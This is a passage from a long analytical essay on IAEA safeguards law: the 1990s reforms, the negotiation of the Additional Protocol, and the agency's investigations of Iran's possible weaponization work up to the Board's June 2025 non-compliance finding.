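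The proposals on trade were cut back the most. In January 1992 the Secretariat asked for reports on exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, with inspectors to verify them. Canada and the United States, among others, doubted that verification was worth the cost, and Japan objected that the equipment proposal went beyond INFCIRC/153. By February 1993 only a voluntary scheme was left, in which participating states would report exports and imports of nuclear material and exports of listed equipment. Inspectors gained no new right to check the reports. Developing countries also ensured that the list could grow only with the Board's approval, so that a group of supplier states could not extend it alone.

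Later in 1993 the agency's expert advisory group proposed adding environmental sampling and a wider search for undeclared activities. Germany worried that the agency would look like an "international police force", and India feared "police on the prowl". The Board asked for a closer study of the legal, financial and political consequences.

That study was Programme 93+2, which began in late 1993 and had two years to produce proposals. Its small staff included a manager, six task officers and representatives of the legal and external relations divisions. Its remit included cutting the cost of inspections as well as finding hidden plants. In 1995 the Secretariat divided the resulting measures into Part 1, which the agency could carry out under existing agreements, and Part 2, which needed new legal authority from each state.

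The distinction between existing and new authority was often fine. Inspectors could already arrive unannounced at strategic points, but needed new authority to do so elsewhere on the site. They could already ask about fuel-cycle research, but only if it used nuclear material. Part 1 included environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access. The lawyers relied on paragraph 74 of INFCIRC/153, which permits surveillance and "other objective methods" that have proved technically feasible. Diplomats wrote that clause in 1971, two decades before the agency first took such samples.

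In March 1995 the Board said that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of what states declare. In June it took note of the plan for Part 1 and urged states to cooperate. Part 2 became the basis of the 1997 Additional Protocol.

### Did the agency always have to look for what was missing?

Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, maintains that the Board added nothing to the law. She argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the early focus on declared material was "a practical rather than legal matter". In training material from PNNL, a US national laboratory, she recalls turning the ideas of Programme 93+2 into the draft Protocol.

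Her case begins with the wording of INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 1, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Paragraph 2 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of it. During the drafting, one government proposed limiting inspection "solely" to material that a state reports, but the other negotiators rejected this. Paragraph 19 also supports her reading, because it lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material the state should have declared but did not.

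Rockwood adds that the Board asked the agency in September 1991 to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete, and in February 1993 to do the same for North Korea's, before anyone had planned a Protocol. On her account, the agency always had this duty, and the Protocol gave it better tools for carrying it out.

The legal scholar Daniel Joyner calls this revisionist in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014). He notes that paragraph 2 requires safeguards "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and that all of those terms except the special inspection are procedures for checking what a state has declared. In his view the agency's tools define its authority, because no sensible drafter would impose a duty and supply the means for only half of it. He also denies that Board decisions can settle the question, because each safeguards agreement is a treaty between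 the agency and one state, and one party cannot reinterpret a treaty alone.

History also supports Joyner. He quotes the agency's official history, in which David Fischer described the 1971 system as "largely one of auditing" a state's accounts. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the agency's legal office when Iraq's programme came to light, later wrote that for decades governments had expected the agency to verify only what states declared. Rockwood herself calls the narrow view "then-conventional", though "ill-founded".

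Rockwood has the better reading of the duty. Joyner accepts special inspections, which make little sense unless the agency is responsible for more than the declared material. He objects that her reading would let inspectors go anywhere, as often as they liked, and would make the Protocol pointless or even a restriction. But Rockwood does not claim such access, and she says the Protocol was needed because the old agreement gave the agency limited tools.

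Joyner's argument about the agency's powers is stronger. In 1995 the Secretariat itself told the Board that it should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied, and that the agency could not interpret them alone. In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), he also cites the second volume of Rosenthal and colleagues' history, where they conclude that the Protocol's existence suggests, politically "if not also legally", that the agency lacked the Protocol's powers without it. This passage concerns the powers, however, and the same historians write in their first volume that the basic undertakings of INFCIRC/153 cover both correctness and completeness.

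If Joyner is right, a state without a Protocol in force can refuse to answer questions about undeclared material unless the agency invokes a special inspection. The agency has rejected this view. In reports on Iran, its Director General wrote that paragraph 2 "authorizes and requires" the agency to look for undeclared activities, a statement that Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) quotes with disapproval.

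The changes of 1991 to 1995 therefore mostly made fuller use of the old mandate, although they greatly expanded inspectors' work. Inspectors began to look for secret plants as well as check accounts, and the Board did not have to amend any safeguards agreements. An AI enforcer with a broadly worded duty could expand its work in the same way, and faster if its inspectors were software. The need for consent held the IAEA back. Where the Secretariat found no existing paragraph to rely on, as with reports on equipment, it had to settle for voluntary cooperation or ask each state to sign a new agreement.

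## What did the Additional Protocol add, and what did states cut from it?

The second part of the reform needed each state's consent, so the Secretariat drafted a model agreement and governments bargained over it. In June 1996 the Board set up a negotiating body, Committee 24. Representatives of 61 states attended each of its first three sessions, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). The committee met four times between July 1996 and April 1997, for less than a month in all. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes this speed to the nearly complete draft available when the talks began. The Board approved the result, INFCIRC/540, on 15 May 1997.

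Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, describes the Protocol's aim as turning inspectors "from accountants to detectives", but he warns that it does not let them go anywhere at any time.

### What a state must declare

Under the older agreement, a state reports its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Article 2 of the Protocol also requires it to report related sites, activities and plans. Within 180 days of the Protocol taking effect, the state must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. Iraq would have had to account for the buildings next to its reactors at Tuwaitha. The state must also report its uranium mines and concentration plants, material still too impure for full accounting, and certain wastes on which safeguards have ended. It must list fuel-cycle research it funds or controls, even if the research uses no nuclear material, and outline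 its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

Two annexes extend the declaration to factories and trade. Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or building hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material remotely. Each year the state reports where these activities take place and on what scale. Annex II lists equipment and materials made specially for nuclear plants, and the state reports every export of them each quarter. Hirsch gives an example of a place the old declaration left out, the Kalaye Electric workshop, which Iran admitted in 2003 was making centrifuge parts.

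Analysts in Vienna compare these reports with each other and with other evidence. If public trade data include a nuclear-related export that the seller's government did not declare, the agency can ask for an explanation and may then ask for access, as Goodman and Stern explain in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*. The agency can also learn something from export reports about buyer states that have no Protocol.

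### Where inspectors may go, and why

The Protocol calls the new visits "complementary access". Hirsch writes that negotiators wanted a less confrontational term than "special inspection". Under Articles 4 to 6, the inspectors' rights depend on the kind of place they want to see.

| Place | Permitted purpose | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site, or another declared place with nuclear material, such as a mine | To check that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors | The Protocol makes no exception |
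| A decommissioned plant | To confirm that it is still out of use | The same | The Protocol makes no exception |
| A declared factory or laboratory without nuclear material | To resolve a question or inconsistency | The same, and examine production and shipping records | The state must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Any other place the agency names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, and look around or use detectors only if the samples do not settle the matter | The state must make the same effort, nearby or by other means |

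The agency normally gives 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already on a site for a routine inspection or a design check, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency decides what counts as exceptional. In field trials, inspectors reached the place they asked for within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

The second volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) records several attempts to lengthen these periods. Algeria asked for 36 hours everywhere, and Egypt and Syria for at least 48. These attempts failed, partly because the standard safeguards agreement already allowed some inspections without notice. Short notice is valuable because a state would find it very hard to remove a row of centrifuges in two hours,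 but might be able to empty a small laboratory in a day.

Article 7 lets a state ask for "managed access", under which it might cover equipment or switch off computer screens before inspectors enter. It may do this to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. Germany wanted to add classified information to the list. The Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it liked, and the committee left the term out.

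Managed access must not prevent the inspectors from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is there. Greece wanted the text to say that the agency decides what is necessary. The chairman replied that everyone already understood this, so the point appears only in the minutes, where a reluctant government can more easily dispute it.

The Protocol also restricts environmental sampling. Inspectors may take dust, soil or water at a particular place, but they may not sample across a wide area until the Board has approved the technique and its procedures. China doubted that wide-area sampling would work and expressed concern about its cost and the risk to secrets. European states pointed out that their borders are close together and their rivers cross several countries, so it could be hard to tell whose plant had left a trace. These doubts were reasonable, but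 the approval requirement delayed the measure best suited to finding an undeclared plant like Al Tarmiya.

### The materials that left the list

The Secretariat's draft of May 1996 listed 16 kinds of manufacturing for states to report. Four of them were the production of beryllium, boron-10, enriched lithium and tritium. All four materials have civilian uses, but beryllium can also reflect neutrons back into a bomb's core, and lithium and tritium are ingredients of hydrogen bombs. A little tritium can "boost" an ordinary fission bomb, making it more powerful.

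Japan asked the committee to delete lithium and tritium because they were for hydrogen bombs, which a state cannot build without first having an atomic bomb. It argued that if the new safeguards stopped states from getting atomic bombs, nobody would need to worry about them. This assumes that the safeguards will work, but a second warning sign is most useful when the first has failed. Australia, New Zealand, Algeria and Austria answered that tritium was also important for boosted fission weapons, which a reasonably competent state could build in its first weapons programme.

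The chairman's draft of October 1996 dropped the first material, enriched lithium. In January 1997 Canada presented a compromise list, based on informal consultations, that also omitted beryllium, boron-10 and tritium. Greece, Sweden, Austria and Finland tried to restore beryllium, arguing that it indicated a state's manufacturing capacity and could help a research reactor produce strategic materials. Japan, Algeria and the United States replied that other materials, including water, could serve the same purpose in a reactor.

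Rosenthal and colleagues list the Secretariat among those who argued for leaving beryllium out, but also credit it with "a strong case" for keeping all three remaining materials, including beryllium. The Secretariat said the list was meant to reveal processes by which a state could obtain nuclear material, and that the existence of tritium showed there was nuclear material somewhere. That is a good argument for listing tritium, which is usually made in reactors. The Secretariat then agreed to drop all three, and the chairman asked, on the record, that states report on them voluntarily.

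Canada's principle was that every item on its list should relate directly to reactors, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. The list added three reprocessing items that were missing from the Secretariat's, including hot cells, so the final annex has 15 activities, only one fewer than the Secretariat proposed. But the states had removed the materials most clearly linked to bomb design and added more of the fuel cycle, which kept the new powers close to the agency's old subject.

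The Secretariat had dropped exports of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, even earlier. Its first two drafts gave them their own category. The third, written before the committee first met, replaced that category with a general clause that let the Board specify further items, and the final text refers only to Annex II. A state must therefore report the export of a centrifuge rotor tube, but not of the flow-forming machine typically used to make one. Iraq's secret programme had relied on imports of both kinds of goods.

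### Imports, output and repairs

The Secretariat also wanted states to report their imports of listed equipment where they had the information. Germany, Switzerland, Spain and Egypt proposed deleting this provision, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and others defended it. Many countries had no licensing system for such imports, so requiring reports of all of them would have created new paperwork for governments and firms. Under the compromise, the exporting state reports each shipment, and the importing state confirms it only if the agency asks.

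This works well when the exporter is honest and has a Protocol, but badly against smuggling, because the agency can ask the buyer to confirm only a shipment that another state has reported. Austria had wanted importers to say where and how they would use the equipment, which would have given the agency a second account to check. The final rule lets a dishonest buyer say nothing. Under Austria's proposal, that buyer might have lied, but the false declaration would itself have been a breach that inspectors could later expose.

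The committee also removed the Secretariat's request for the annual output and capacity of each factory on the list. Brazil called these figures sensitive and said a state should be able to withhold them, and Belgium expected firms to resist revealing their actual output. The United States replied that a large gap between capacity and output might point to secret work. Germany thought rough estimates would be enough to show such a gap. The final text requires states to describe only the "scale of operations", a term nobody defined.

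The committee also cut maintenance of listed equipment from the annex. The Secretariat had pointed out that a state might use sensitive machines it had not made, and would then have to maintain them. In electromagnetic separation, the method Iraq had chosen, workers also recover a significant amount of enriched uranium during maintenance. But the committee decided that a state would rarely, if ever, do only maintenance and do all of it at places it did not already have to report.

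### The rule against "mechanistic" checks

Under the older system, inspectors had to reach a conclusion on every material balance, usually once a year. Many governments felt that the Secretariat sometimes did this without asking whether the work was useful. They did not want it to treat thousands of new facts about buildings, factories and research the same way. Article 4 therefore says that the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the new information. The committee defined neither adverb, and some delegates could not see the difference between them.

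Japan wanted to go further and allow access only to resolve questions and inconsistencies. Brazil at one point wanted to require that an inconsistency be "significant", which would have given states another ground for refusing. Australia, Greece, Sweden and the United States argued that the agency should not need a specific question to get access on nuclear sites. They were right, since inspectors at Tuwaitha could hardly have asked about work that nobody had told them about. Germany helped find the compromise shown in the table, which allows access on a selective basis where there is nuclear material and only for a stated question elsewhere.

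The rule reduces the number of visits but increases the agency's discretion. The committee rejected random selection and set no other criteria, so the Secretariat chooses which buildings to see. Inspectors then have to justify picking out a particular building, while on a fixed schedule they could tell a government that every country gets the same treatment. The Secretariat answered fears of abuse by saying that the Board could always restrain it.

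An AI enforcer would be good at the kind of checking Article 4 forbids, because software could check every declaration every time at little extra cost. Governments would then have to decide what they had objected to in 1997. Automation might remove much of the problem if they had objected to the burden of repeated visits, but it would make the problem worse if they had objected to such thorough checking.

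### Secrecy, law, sovereignty and cost

Industrial secrecy mattered most to countries with large nuclear industries. Germany wanted to protect centrifuge designs because the technology was valuable and because a leak could help another state build a bomb. Firms also feared losing ground to competitors in countries with lighter obligations. According to Hirsch, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted a stronger text partly because it would not apply to the United States. President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as the NPT allowed.

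Japan also asked for detailed confidentiality rules like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and South Korea proposed an independent commission to monitor them. Spain said that the agency had never had a problem with leaks but would now hold more sensitive information. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain "a stringent regime" for protecting secrets, and the Board approves and reviews that regime. The committee left the detailed procedures out of the text so that the agency could update them.

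The legal objections arose because the Protocol reached into private business. Governments already regulated nuclear plants closely, but they often had no power to demand information from a machine shop or to send a foreign inspector into it. Germany and Belgium first proposed making the duty to report subject to national law. The Secretariat replied that a state could then neutralize the Protocol by passing a law.

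The committee settled on the phrase "every reasonable effort" for the hardest cases, which include private research on enrichment, reprocessing and some kinds of waste treatment. States do not have to report other private fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, such as work on reactor design. Mexico warned that the phrase was imprecise and might create loopholes, while the United Kingdom and the chairman insisted it was a serious obligation. Both sides were right, because the phrase obliges a government to look for another way to satisfy the agency but also lets a dishonest government blame its own courts for a delay. If the substitute is not good enough, the agency can still use its older right to ask for a special inspection.

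Egypt wanted the preamble to take account of each state's constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". Chile, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Algeria supported this in January 1997, but 17 other states opposed it, and the chairman concluded that the paragraph should be dropped. Opponents argued that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty. Germany was among them, although it had fought hard for private property rights elsewhere in the text. That concern arose from a specific conflict with its constitution, whereas a general exception for sovereignty could have excused almost any refusal.

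Cost was a weaker but widespread motive. Under the preamble, the agency is to keep the frequency and intensity of its new activities to the minimum consistent with stronger and more efficient safeguards. The United Kingdom, Belgium, Spain and Germany wanted wide-area sampling to be shown to be cost-effective before inspectors used it, but the final text does not require this.

### Who has joined, and what is out of date

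The Board made the model the standard for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and ruled out partial versions for these states, but it did not require them to sign. At the end of 2024, 45 of these 182 states had no Protocol in force. The five nuclear-weapon states and India have protocols with different terms.

The 45 included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Iran signed a Protocol in 2003 and applied it for several years without ratifying it, but stopped in February 2021. This gap is serious because Brazil and Iran have both built enrichment plants, and inspectors most need to look for undeclared sites in states with that technology.

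All six states had argued in Committee 24 for tighter limits on the agency or more protection for states. So had Germany, Japan and Belgium, which later brought Protocols into force. The concessions on secrecy and private property therefore probably helped win over the industrial countries, but they did not win over the six, some of which had asked for much more, such as the clause on sovereignty.

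The committee expected the two annexes to become outdated, so it made them easy to amend. The Board can amend either one on the advice of a group of experts that any member state may join. The change binds every state with a Protocol four months later, without a new signature or ratification. Spain had wanted the General Conference to approve changes instead, and Egypt had wanted each state to approve them.

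According to Goodman and Stern, nobody had formally proposed a change to Annex II by 2023. It still reproduced an export-control list from the mid-1990s, which the supplier states had since amended 13 times for their own use. A government may therefore require a licence to export a newly listed item but have no duty to tell the IAEA about the sale.

The procedure is easy, but using it carries a political risk that probably helps explain the delay. Once the Board opens the lists, any member state can send an expert to argue over them, and the old disputes about tritium and dual-use goods could return. Still, the Board has the legal power to put tritium back. The agency's view of weapons-related materials has stayed narrow partly because, at least until 2023, no government had formally asked the Board to widen it.

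## May the IAEA investigate weapons work that uses no nuclear material?

The Additional Protocol does not mention weaponization, the work of turning nuclear material into a working weapon. The Secretariat had proposed that states declare such work, but governments left it out, according to *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (2015), a study by the nuclear-policy analyst Mark Hibbs for Vertic, a British treaty-verification organisation. Much of this work needs no uranium or plutonium. Engineers can test detonators on ordinary explosives, squeeze a dummy tungsten core, and simulate the nuclear explosion on a computer.

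This omission became a practical problem during the IAEA's investigation of Iran, which began in 2002. In late 2003 inspectors discovered that Iran had irradiated samples of bismuth, a metal. Irradiating bismuth produces polonium-210, which can help start the chain reaction in a bomb. Ford (2012), in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, points out that Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to report the experiment, because bismuth is not nuclear material.

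### What the law allows

Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, took a cautious view of his powers. In 2005 he said the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. In February 2006 he told the Board that without "some nexus to nuclear material" the agency had limited legal authority to pursue possible weapons work.

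This rule works only if the state does not have the final say on where its nuclear material is. When inspectors asked to visit the Kalaye Electric workshop in 2003, Iran answered that the agency had no jurisdiction, because all the nuclear material in the country was already declared. Iran renovated the building before letting them in, but their dust samples still contained enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas it had never declared.

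The Secretariat later claimed wider authority in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report on Iran. It wrote that it looks for signs of nuclear-related activities, "including weaponization", in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The argument depends on the agency having authority to check that a state's declaration is complete. A country designing a warhead will need a core for it, so evidence of the design is a reason to ask whether the country has undeclared uranium. Rockwood's view that the agency must look for undeclared material supports this argument. The argument fails if, as Joyner holds, the agency may check only what a state declares. According to Ford, Joyner's critique treats nearly the whole investigation of Iran as unlawful.

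The IAEA's duty to check that a state's declarations are complete gives it stronger grounds for asking questions than for entering buildings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency does not have to show a link to nuclear material before it requests access. But member states disagree about its right to enter sites that may have none, and the Board would be more likely to approve a special inspection if the link to nuclear material were close.

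Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, defends the investigation on different grounds. He concedes that weapons work without nuclear material would not ordinarily fall under Iran's safeguards agreement, and relies instead on the UN Security Council's authority. In February 2006 the Board asked Iran for access to individuals, purchasing records, dual-use equipment and certain military workshops, acknowledging that these requests went "beyond the formal requirements" of the safeguards agreement and the Protocol. The Council made them binding later that year. UN members must carry out such decisions, including through the international agencies they belong to, so Ford sees nothing improper in the IAEA doing the extra work. Iran rejected the Council's authority and called any extra cooperation voluntary.

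A former Western diplomat quoted in the Vertic study thought the Board's wording reflected ElBaradei's caution rather than the true limit of the agency's powers. He compared weaponization with tritium production, which governments had left out of the Protocol. He thought it "absurd" to conclude from this omission that the agency could not pursue a report of secret production. The comparison only partly supports his view, because a state usually makes tritium in a reactor, which contains nuclear material, but can test a detonator without any.

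Ford's position fits the texts best. Under the safeguards agreement, the agency may ask about a warhead because the answer bears on undeclared uranium. To inspect a missile workshop, it needs the state's consent or a Security Council order. The agency can lose this wider power, because states can withdraw their consent and the Council can end its resolutions.

### The warhead file

In 2005 the agency learned of more than a thousand pages of Iranian documents, supplied by a member state. They described tests of high explosives, a project to make a uranium compound called green salt, and a redesign of the Shahab 3 missile's nose to hold a new payload. Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries in a 117-page reply in May 2008, but at a meeting that month it agreed that the payload information, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme.

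At that point the agency could not show Iran any connection between the uranium project and the missile project. ElBaradei had also told the Board that inspectors had not detected any actual use of nuclear material in the alleged studies. The agency later saw documents that linked the two projects, and so connected the missile work to nuclear material, at least on paper. In these documents, "Project 5" was to supply uranium for a secret enrichment programme, and Iran would turn the enriched uranium into metal for the "Project 111" warhead.

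ElBaradei resisted pressure from some of his staff and from Western governments to report formally on the file. His successor, Yukiya Amano, published a summary of it in November 2011 as an annex to his regular report. Russia had warned that Iran's leaders could never admit to the allegations once the agency made them public.

The annex drew on information from more than ten governments as well as the agency's own interviews, satellite images and searches of scientific papers. The agency had met a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. He was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help make tiny industrial diamonds. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011), a news report published the same day, called the evidence substantial for work before 2003 but shaky for later work.

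The table compares the main allegations with the IAEA's conclusions four years later in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

| Alleged work | Link to nuclear material | Conclusion in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Producing uranium for a secret enrichment programme | Direct | No sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond what Iran had since declared; the green salt process was technically flawed |
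| Preparing to make uranium metal parts for a bomb core | Uranium was the intended material, but the preparatory work used none | No activities directly traceable to the bomb-part instructions Iran had received |
| Testing a capsule that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction | Direct, if the capsule contained nuclear material as alleged | One piece of evidence was weaker than the agency had thought; no firm conclusion |
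| Simulating a bomb core on a computer | The calculations concerned uranium but used none | Iran did this before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but the work was incomplete and fragmented |
| Developing fast detonators and a system to set off explosives evenly around a core | None needed | Both had features relevant to a nuclear bomb, and both had some other uses |
| Fitting a round payload into the Shahab 3 missile | Only through the documents linking Projects 5 and 111 | Two of the workshops named in the documents existed; no other new information |

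The agency's best evidence often concerned the work least connected to nuclear material. It could examine detonators and visit workshops, but it found no secret source of uranium. The documents linked these activities to a single programme, so much of the agency's legal case depended on whether the documents were genuine.

Iran said that someone could easily have fabricated electronic files. The agency replied that the collection was too large, detailed and technically consistent for that to be likely. That is reasonable, but a capable intelligence service might also produce a detailed forgery, so independent checks count for more. Some of these checks supported the documents. Iran confirmed that the foreign expert had been in the country and confirmed much of the agency's information about which organisational structures had existed, but denied that those structures had been part of a weapons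 programme.

### Parchin

The agency's hardest case was a building at Parchin, a military complex. Governments told the agency that Iran had installed a large steel cylinder there in 2000 and then constructed the building around it. The cylinder matched the foreign expert's design for a chamber that could contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosives. Engineers can use such a chamber to test whether explosives compress a dummy core evenly.

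Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005, with Iran's permission, after an earlier tip about explosives tests "possibly in association with nuclear materials". They used satellite images to choose the areas to visit, none of which included this building. In February 2012 they asked to see it.

The link to nuclear material was weak. The IAEA described explosives tests with either nuclear material or a substitute as a strong sign of possible weapon development. It noted that a chamber could keep nuclear material from contaminating the site, but it also had information that Iran had made dummy bomb parts from tungsten. If Iran had used only tungsten at Parchin, inspectors could have found the chamber and confirmed the tests without finding any undeclared nuclear material.

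Satellite images taken after the request showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground over a wide area. Amano and his head of safeguards entered the building on 20 September 2015, under an arrangement with Iran that also provided for environmental sampling. They saw signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber. New satellite images supported the earlier evidence that a large cylindrical object had been there in the summer of 2000.

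The samples contained two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, but the IAEA judged that two were too few to indicate any use of nuclear material. It also tested Iran's claim that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, and found none of the compounds that would have indicated long-term storage. This is only weak evidence against Iran's account, because renovation thorough enough to remove uranium could have removed chemical traces too. The agency concluded that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" verification.

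### A weapons effort without a finding of diversion

The agency reached its final assessment in December 2015, on a timetable it had agreed with Iran alongside that year's nuclear deal. Iran submitted written explanations in August, the agency sent questions in September, and experts from both sides then met in Tehran.

Some of these exchanges had nothing to do with uranium. Iran said it had developed its fast detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and listed five such accidents. The agency found that the accidents did not fit the period in question and were unrelated to the detonator programme. In October 2015 Iran listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also refused to discuss its computer models of high explosives because of their conventional military uses. That reason was plausible, but the refusal left the agency unable to test Iran's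 explanation.

The assessment concluded that Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear bomb as a "coordinated effort" before the end of 2003, and some further work afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material in connection with it. Any nuclear material the programme might have had was too little to distinguish from normal accounting errors.

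The Board noted the report on 15 December 2015 and closed its consideration of the matter. The agency had concluded that Iran, a state without nuclear weapons, had run an organised effort relevant to making one, but the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance for that effort. One explanation is that there had been no finding of diversion. Another is that the governments that had just concluded the nuclear deal wanted to put it into effect. The record does not show which mattered more.

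### From the seized archive to uranium traces

In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA now has the whole archive, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has long followed Iran's programme. The agency had paused its investigation after the 2015 deal. According to the institute, the IAEA spent 2018 and 2019 reviewing all the information it held, and then asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities.

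The agency concentrated on places where there might have been uranium rather than reopening its whole warhead investigation, probably partly for legal reasons. The Security Council resolutions behind its earlier questions about military workshops had ended in January 2016, although a newer one still required Iran to cooperate on outstanding issues. For its new requests, the agency relied on the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying voluntarily. Both focus on nuclear material and the fuel cycle.

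Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three places Iran had never declared. Iran gave its account in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), a reply to the agency's May 2025 report.

The agency believed that Iran had run a secret pilot-scale plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003. Iran said that workers there had extracted sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical, until 2004. The agency found no trace of the chemical, and Iran replied that this did not prove the extraction had never happened.

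The agency believed that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad, a warehouse site. Iran said that the site stored detergents, food, cloth and scrap metal, and that inspectors had concluded too much from one poor satellite image.

At Marivan, the agency suspected explosives tests and had photographs of what it believed were neutron detectors. Iran said the site had been a mine and that the explosions there had safely destroyed old munitions. In May 2023 the agency accepted that Iran had given a possible explanation for the uranium there, and stopped treating the site as an outstanding issue.

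Marivan also appeared in the agency's earlier file on warhead work. According to the 2011 annex, Iran set off a hemispherical explosive charge in 2003 and recorded the flash through optical fibres. The annex placed this test in the Marivan region, which the agency corrected in 2015 to a location called "Marivan". A fourth place under investigation, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, had housed the research centre where, according to the annex, Iran first organised its secret nuclear work. At both places, inspectors who were asking about undeclared uranium were led back to the weapons programme.

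Iran's general objection was that the allegations came from Israel, which it regards as an enemy that fabricates documents. Dust samples partly answer this, because a laboratory can identify uranium regardless of who suggested where to look. Iran then argued that saboteurs had probably planted the particles. In a September 2023 letter, it inferred this largely from having found no other explanation, which is weak evidence. Iran later said its security services had found further clues, but the agency did not consider the matter resolved.

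### A few kilograms of uranium metal

Normal accounting is poorly suited to this kind of investigation, as a dispute over uranium at Iran's Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory shows. In August 2011 inspectors measured 19.8 kg less natural uranium there than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared, a 7% difference. The material came from experiments in making uranium metal. In 2014 the agency decided that the difference was within measurement error.

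Inspectors again found a discrepancy in 2022, after Iran had used another plant to dissolve uranium metal and waste from the laboratory. In a note published by its state news agency (IRNA, *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors*, 2024), Iran blamed losses in recovering uranium from "dirty waste". It corrected its accounts in February 2024, and the IAEA considered the discrepancy rectified. Iran withdrew the correction that October, which reopened the question.

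A significant quantity of natural uranium is ten tonnes, so 19.8 kg is about 0.2% of that amount. No one could make a bomb core from it. But a few kilograms of natural uranium metal could be very useful for testing bomb components, which is why an American ambassador asked in 2024 whether some was missing and what Iran had used it for. Such tests need far less than a significant quantity, so even weapons work that uses nuclear material can escape material accounting.

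### The May 2025 report and the Board's finding

In November 2024 the Board asked Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, for a comprehensive assessment of "the possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material", according to the IAEA's resulting report. The Board did not ask for a new history of Iran's warhead work.

The report, which Grossi delivered on 31 May 2025, connected the four places with one another and with the uranium missing from the laboratory. The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of its activities had used undeclared nuclear material. Iran had later kept material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and the agency did not know where it had gone.

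According to Iran's reply, the report described a disc of natural uranium metal and the production of "explosively-driven neutron sources" at Lavisan-Shian. In these devices, explosives compress a small component to release neutrons. The 2011 annex had already mentioned tests of such a component. In 2025 the agency linked this work to a specific piece of uranium, which put this part of the weapons work within its ordinary mandate.

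Iran protested that it had never seen these claims before. If that is true, the complaint is fair, because a state should have a chance to answer an accusation before the agency sends it to 35 governments. Iran also argued that the Board's 2015 decision had closed the whole matter. This argument is weaker, because the decision ended the Board's consideration of the issues then before it and could not excuse Iran from explaining uranium that inspectors found years later.

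The agency also said that it had no credible indications of an undeclared structured nuclear programme in Iran at the time of the report. Iran emphasised this statement, which limits what the report could prove about Iran's intentions in 2025. But Iran could still have broken its agreement, because the duty to declare nuclear material has no expiry date. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that called for diplomacy with Iran, judged the case for a breach clear and compelling in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

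On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate fully with the investigation. It demanded that Iran credibly explain the uranium particles at the two remaining sites, disclose the current location of the material or contaminated equipment, and provide any documents, answers, access and samples the agency needed for that purpose. The Congressional Research Service's summary of these demands does not mention detonators, missiles or computer models. The Board delayed the required report to the Security Council to give Iran a last chance to cooperate, but Israel attacked Iran the next day.

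The Board had found Iran in non-compliance once before, in September 2005, after Iran admitted to importing, processing and enriching uranium without telling the agency. Both findings therefore concerned undeclared nuclear material, and in twenty years the Board never found Iran in non-compliance for weapons work alone.

### Too timid, or beyond its mandate?

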